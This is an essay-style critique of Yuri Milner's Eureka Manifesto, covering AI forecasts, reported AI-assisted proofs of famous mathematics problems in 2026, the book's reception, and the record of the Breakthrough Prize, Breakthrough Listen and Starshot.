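The book's summary page lists "to ensure our survival" as the first reason to embrace the Mission. By the standard Milner applies to silicon minds, however, the Mission could succeed after the last human had died. In the chapter on asteroids and dying stars, "our" means people, which is why the argument appeals to readers who care little about cosmology, but in the chapter on AI it also includes whatever people leave behind. Someone who supports the Mission in order to survive gains nothing if machines fulfill it after humans are gone.

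The sentence about destiny can also be read more mildly, as consolation for being overtaken by machines, without suggesting that people should disappear. Milner says that the type of intelligence is unimportant "from the point of view of the Mission", which allows that it may matter from other points of view. He expects AI to improve human lives, imagines distant descendants who are "carbon, silicon, or both", and hopes in the postscript that his daughters or their children will see revolutionary changes to human bodies and minds. His wish for as many civilizations as possible also supports this reading, since it suggests that humans and machines together have a better chance of success than machines alone.

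This reading fits the rest of the book better, but it leaves people as a kind of backup. Milner also does not explain how they would keep a place beside minds far more capable than their own. He writes only about machines taking over discovery. In November 2026, after an AI helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, the head of AI at Meta warned against a broader "handover of society to AI", as reported in Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026). If science gives people control over nature, as Milner argues, whoever does the science is likely to end up with that control, so it may be hard to hand over discovery without also handing over society.

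He also doesn't address whether silicon minds would be conscious. His image of the Universe waking up suggests experience as well as information. Yet he judges models by how well they predict, and a machine that predicted everything and felt nothing would succeed by that measure. If such machines outlived humanity, the Universe would still contain excellent records, but nobody would be conscious of them.

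### The forty-year forecast

Milner writes that AI researchers in a recent survey expected AI to make the leap to doing science in about forty years, on average. That matches the survey's combined forecast, which had a median year of 2061, forty years after the book. But Grace and colleagues collected the answers five years before the book, in May and June 2016, from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. The forecast was also about something much broader than doing science, namely machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other questions in the survey come closer to what Milner had in mind.

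| What AI would have to do | Time to a 50% chance, from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 34 years | Done by 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 43 years | Proofs well beyond this level, on problems that people chose |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 45 years | Not yet |
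| Do the job of an AI researcher | 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied | AI does a growing share |

The forecasts behind the forty-year figure varied widely. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Grace and colleagues asked another group when every occupation would be automated, which is logically much the same question, and the answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for the question about tasks.

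Researchers' forecasts for advanced AI held steady for a while, then moved earlier. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most recent large survey puts the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey taken one year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s.

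AI has advanced faster in mathematics than any of these dates would suggest. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude. By his own account, he guided the approach at first, but Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

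Twelve days later Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem and credited it to an internal Claude model. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The audit's own computer checks also passed. The Riemann proof fits Milner's 2015 picture of a brain plus a computer, but humans contributed much less to the second result.

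AI has therefore begun to do part of what Milner meant by science about thirty years before the date he gave. It has mastered the part that needs no laboratory. Milner also expected AI to collect data and run experiments, which depend on equipment and on natural processes that cannot always be sped up.

### Can people still understand the answers?

The two proofs are an early test of Milner's suggestion that machines will find solutions people cannot comprehend. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and did not publish a paper explaining it. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.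 Landymore calls the result "basically incomprehensible" and describes mathematicians who doubt the value of proofs that teach them nothing.

Mathematicians nevertheless knew within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they confirmed this. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the logic. None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Milner does not anticipate that people could be certain an answer is right before they know why.

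Most of the original's length turned out to be padding. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check the next day. Another edition, of 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read.

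People have also started to follow the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarizes it in three sentences. Roughly, arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, and analysis shows that a zero of Riemann's zeta function on one side of the predicted line would violate that bound. The function's symmetry rules out zeros on the other side. Almost all the difficulty lies in proving the bound. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The November 22 draft does not yet prove the bound, but reduces it to thirteen unproved hypotheses.

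The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long, as Antipov noted in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), and people could read it at once. Mathematicians could understand its short answer to the problem but had failed to find it for decades.

Milner's first stage has therefore arrived, since nobody can fully explain how Claude came up with either proof. The second has not, at least in these two cases. Bad exposition and lack of time have made the Riemann proof hard to understand, and AI is helping with both. There is no sign yet that the human brain is structurally unable to understand it. The third stage, in which machines ask questions that people cannot grasp, remains untested here because mathematicians posed both problems long before computers could work on them.

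## How was the manifesto received, and what have Milner's own projects achieved?

Milner writes that science advances when people compare rival ideas, criticize them and throw out the bad ones. His book has received little such scrutiny. There is no known review of it in a major English-language newspaper, science magazine or academic journal. Most of the coverage comes from small or regional websites, is favorable and largely restates the book.

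### Three years late and nearly all praise

Many of these articles date from 2024 or later. Banks's *Reviewing Yuri Milner's Eureka Manifesto* (2024), published by The Exeter Daily, a local news site in England, goes through the chapters in order and recommends the book without objection. The Exeter Daily's *You are the Universe Waking Up* and The Future of Things' *An In-Depth Look at Yuri Milner's Eureka Manifesto* are similar. Business in the News' *From Yuri Milner to Richard Branson* (2024) lists the manifesto with business books by Richard Branson, Mark Cuban and Peter Thiel, although Milner writes almost nothing in it about running a company.

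Some of the articles contain errors that basic checking would have caught. According to a review on ZME Science, more than 2,300 teenagers from over 200 countries sent nearly 30,000 videos to Milner's science contest in 2024. That would be about 13 videos each, from more countries than the United Nations has members. In February 2026, Space Coast Daily's *Humanity Returns to Deep Space* described Starshot as still developing its technology, about two years after the project had stopped.

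The text of these two articles and of Banks's review carries no sponsorship label, and there is no evidence that Milner or anyone else paid for the coverage. The book is short and free and ends with a one-page summary, which makes it easy to paraphrase.

In *Breakthrough Initiative*, Gurbir (2025) interviewed Pete Worden, who runs Milner's space programs. Worden expected strong evidence of life beyond Earth within a decade, probably from the solar system, but was much less sure about intelligent life.

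Eiso Kant, who co-founded the AI company Poolside, said in October 2024 that the book explained Milner. He said Milner sees progress toward general AI as helping humanity spread across the Universe. Kant had a business connection with Milner, whose firm DST Global joined a funding round for Poolside that same month, according to Bloomberg's *Poolside Raises $500 Million to Build AI Coding Software* (2024). Citi's *Investing in poolside* lists DST Global among the new investors.

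Kant's summary captures Milner's ambition but leaves out its purpose. Milner wants people to settle the Galaxy partly to explore and understand it, and he would be content for machines to do the exploring. He also wants more AI research to serve fundamental science, whereas Poolside makes software for programmers.

### A hostile reading

The most detailed criticism is a blog post, Future and Cosmos' *The Mistakes and Myths of Milner's Manifesto* (2026), which objects to the book almost page by page. Its best point is that calling the origin of life or of the mind a "phase transition" doesn't explain it. Physicists, by contrast, can explain why water freezes when it does. A very small ice crystal tends to melt because extending its surface takes more energy than the additional freezing releases. Above a certain size, the reverse is true, and the crystal grows.

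Milner applies this picture to the history of science, in which early enlightenments dissolve until one survives and spreads. The comparison is vivid and suggests that a scientific culture might need to reach a certain size before it can sustain itself. But Milner does not say what that size is or how anyone could measure it, and he offers even less detail for cells and brains.

The blog then rejects the evolutionary account altogether, arguing that natural selection cannot explain complex cells, large organisms or human minds, and that minds are not made of matter. Here the evidence strongly supports Milner. Mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy, still carry their own DNA, which resembles that of certain bacteria, and they multiply by dividing, as bacteria do. One cell almost certainly did move into another. The blog is right that this merger alone did not produce a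 modern complex cell, but evolution had more than a billion years to develop the cell's other features.

Multicellular life has also evolved from single cells many times. Biologists have watched an early stage in the laboratory. They repeatedly selected the yeast that sank fastest, and within about two months they had clusters of cells that grew and reproduced as units.

The blog's argument is stronger on the origin of life, which nobody has yet explained. Natural selection needs something that already copies itself, so it cannot explain how the first self-copying thing arose. But chemists have found plausible routes to some of the ingredients, and the lack of a full explanation does not prove that life could not have begun naturally.

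Future and Cosmos also complains that Milner makes the first cell sound far too simple by comparing its genes to a fragment of a sentence. It estimates that the simplest cell holds as much information as 100 pages of text. That is about right for cells alive today. Researchers have built a working bacterium with only 531,000 letters of DNA, which at two bits a letter is about 133,000 bytes, or around 70 pages. But the first cells were probably much simpler than any that survive. Milner is also describing how little of the world the cell's genes reflect, not how long they are.

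The blog argues that AI systems understand nothing and treat the most common answer as the true one. Chatbots do sometimes repeat popular mistakes, but Claude could not have solved famous open problems in mathematics a few months later that way, because there was no correct answer for it to repeat. It is harder to say whether Claude understands its proofs, but Milner's plan can succeed either way, as long as the discoveries are real.

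### The Breakthrough Prize and the scientist as hero

Milner and his wife Julia founded the Breakthrough Prize in 2012 with Sergey Brin, Anne Wojcicki, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Each $3 million award is worth more than twice as much as a Nobel. Winners receive it at a televised gala attended by actors, musicians and athletes. A related contest for teenagers, the Breakthrough Junior Challenge, awards a $250,000 college scholarship for a short science video.

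Critics have asked whether so much money should go to so few people. Terence Tao, one of the first winners in mathematics, told The New York Times in 2014 that he found the size of the award ridiculous. He had tried to persuade Milner to give more, smaller prizes. Tao and other early winners later donated some of their prize money to support graduate students from developing countries. A typical winner already has a secure job and a research group. At $100,000 a year, one prize would pay for 30 years of work by researchers at the start of their careers.

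Milner answers that the prize is meant to draw public attention to science. He argues that the public admires athletes and film stars but can hardly name a living scientist, and that this keeps public funding low. A glamorous prize should make scientists famous, their fame should attract students, and a public that cares about science should be willing to pay for it. If this worked, the gain could be far larger than anything $3 million would buy directly.

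There is little evidence that the prize has worked. Milner reports that millions of people have watched the ceremony, but an audience figure cannot show whether they thought more highly of scientists afterward or remembered any of their names. His own book suggests that many did not. In 2021, when the prize was nine years old, he asked whether people could name even one leading scientist now that Stephen Hawking was dead, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

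Future and Cosmos raises a different concern, that hero-worship protects scientists from criticism. It argues that people should examine what scientists say as closely as what politicians say. Milner would presumably agree, since he wants a culture of critical thinking, and his favorite hero, Galileo, is famous for defying authority. Still, students who learn to revere Galileo do not necessarily learn to question today's leading scientists.

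The idea of the scientist as hero also fits modern science badly, because large teams do so much of the work. The prize has made some allowance for this. In 2025 its physics award went to more than 13,000 researchers on four experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the $3 million went toward grants for doctoral students. That was a sensible use of the money, though it will not give the public another scientist as famous as Stephen Hawking.

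### Breakthrough Listen: a million pointings and no signal

Milner and Hawking launched Breakthrough Listen in July 2015 as a ten-year, $100 million search for technosignatures, signs of technology beyond Earth. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that the project has worked with ten major facilities, built up about 42 petabytes of data storage and produced more than 200 papers. The project has continued past its original ten years and now has its headquarters at the University of Oxford.

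Most of its radio searches are for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, which no known natural source produces. The frequency should also drift slightly, because the transmitter and the Earth are both moving. Human technology produces enormous numbers of similar signals. To weed them out, a single-dish telescope points at the star for five minutes and then away from it for five minutes, three times in total. A signal that is still there when the telescope points away must be coming from somewhere else.

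A Listen team found a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, in data that the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded in 2019. It was the first signal to pass all of Listen's tests. The researchers then searched the archive and found dozens of similar signals at other frequencies, some from times when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human.

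Listen has also done what Milner's plan asks of AI developers. *The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026) describes a neural network that examined observations of 820 stars and found eight promising signals in data that an older method had already searched. In June 2024, Liv Butler told readers of The Devon Daily that these eight could be signs of intelligent life. She did not mention that astronomers did not find the signals when they observed the same stars again.

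So far, AI has been more useful for discarding signals. One program, tested on observations of 97 nearby galaxies, removed 99.3 percent of the false alarms that would otherwise have needed closer inspection. In another study, software narrowed down about 100 billion snippets of data enough for people to examine some 20,000 by eye, and they rejected every candidate.

The largest search uses MeerKAT, an array of 64 radio dishes in South Africa. While other astronomers use the telescope, Listen's equipment taps the data and checks interesting stars that happen to be in view. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a test in which the system detected a real signal from a distant machine, the James Webb Space Telescope's radio link. Since mid-2022, the system has made more than 1.2 million usable pointings and added about 29,000 new stars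 a month. At that rate, it would still need about 90 years to cover its list of 32 million stars.

Breakthrough Listen has found no technosignatures. In December 2025 it examined 3I/ATLAS, an interstellar object passing the Earth. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* reports no candidate signals down to a tenth of a watt, roughly the power of a mobile phone.

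Future and Cosmos takes Listen's silence as evidence against Milner's claim that evolution will inevitably create civilizations. The silence is evidence against a galaxy full of powerful beacons aimed at Earth, but it is much less evidence against civilizations that transmit weakly, rarely or in some other way, and almost no evidence against simple life. Croft extends the comparison with a glass of seawater that contains no fish, pointing out that a microscope would show the same glass to be full of life. Listen's archive could already contain a signal that a better method would find.

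The search has also produced some ordinary astronomy. A neural network found 72 bursts from a distant radio source, all of which earlier searches of the same data had missed. Listen's equipment also helped discover a pulsar, the fast-spinning remnant of a dead star.

### Breakthrough Starshot: on hold

Milner announced Starshot with Hawking in New York in April 2016 and pledged $100 million for research. A giant array of lasers on the ground would push a thin, reflective sail to 20 percent of the speed of light in about ten minutes. The sail and its tiny instruments would pass the nearest stars about 20 years later and send back data.

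Light pushes very weakly. A perfectly reflected beam of power *P* exerts a force of 2*P*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, so 100 gigawatts gives about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of one adult. For this force to bring the craft to that speed in ten minutes, the craft can weigh only a few grams. It would also have to survive an average acceleration of about 10,000 times Earth's gravity.

Sarah Scoles's investigation for Scientific American, *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* (October 2025), describes how far work on Starshot got. James Benford, who led the sail team for several years, gives a more favorable account in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026). The two accounts largely agree on the state of the technology.

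| Part | What researchers have done | What Starshot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Combined tens of beams in the laboratory | About 100 million, aimed through a turbulent atmosphere |
| Sail | Joined thin pieces of silicon nitride at the scale of millimeters | A sheet 4 to 5 meters wide that weighs a gram or two |
| Stability | Simulations and small experiments with sails that steer themselves back into the beam | A full-size sail that stays in the beam for ten minutes |
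| Spacecraft | Released 105 tiny satellites into Earth orbit in 2019 | A probe that works for decades after a violent launch |
| Communication | Designs for a laser link | 100 kilobytes sent from over four light-years away |

The figure in the last row would have disappointed Milner. A hundred kilobytes is enough for one small photograph, and according to Mason Peck, an engineer on the project, Milner hoped for video or high-resolution images. Peck said he would have been happy with a single yes-or-no answer about the planet's air.

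Cost is the other great obstacle. Kelvin Long, another participant, told Scientific American that laser power now costs about $100 a watt and would have to fall to between 1 and 5 cents. One hundred gigawatts of lasers would cost $10 trillion at today's price and between $1 billion and $5 billion at Long's target.

Nobody has published accounts that show how much of his $100 million pledge Milner spent. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the project, estimates that about $4.5 million went to some 30 contracts. His own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026) calls the figure absurd and puts the cost of the first phase at $25 million, including meetings, advisers and staff. The two men may be counting different things, and both worked on the project and care about its reputation. Even on Benford's estimate, three-quarters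 of the pledge remained unspent.

They also disagree about whether Starshot failed. Cartlidge writes in *New Optics for Interstellar Flight* that the project "appears to have bitten the dust". Benford argues that the first phase was meant only to look for fatal flaws and found none. He says the project paused in 2024 to reorganize and seek wider support. Worden told Scientific American that the program was on hold and that he was trying to pass parts of it to others. A summary report from September 2023 was still unpublished in March 2026.

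Benford is right that the research was worthwhile, but "a success" is generous for ideas that engineers have not yet tested at anything near full scale. Milner had also promised considerably more than a search for flaws. In the manifesto, he criticizes humanity for neglecting long-term goals, yet his own boldest long-term project ran for about eight years, while Lubin thinks an interstellar probe would take 30 to 50 years.

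Stopping may still have been reasonable. Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist who joined at the start, compares Starshot with medieval cathedrals, whose builders could work for 200 years because their methods hardly changed. Technology now changes so fast that much of what engineers build today may be useless to whoever finally launches a probe. If other industries are going to make lasers thousands of times cheaper, it makes sense to wait. But the people who worked on Starshot have moved to other projects, and Benford warns that their successors will have to relearn much of what they knew.
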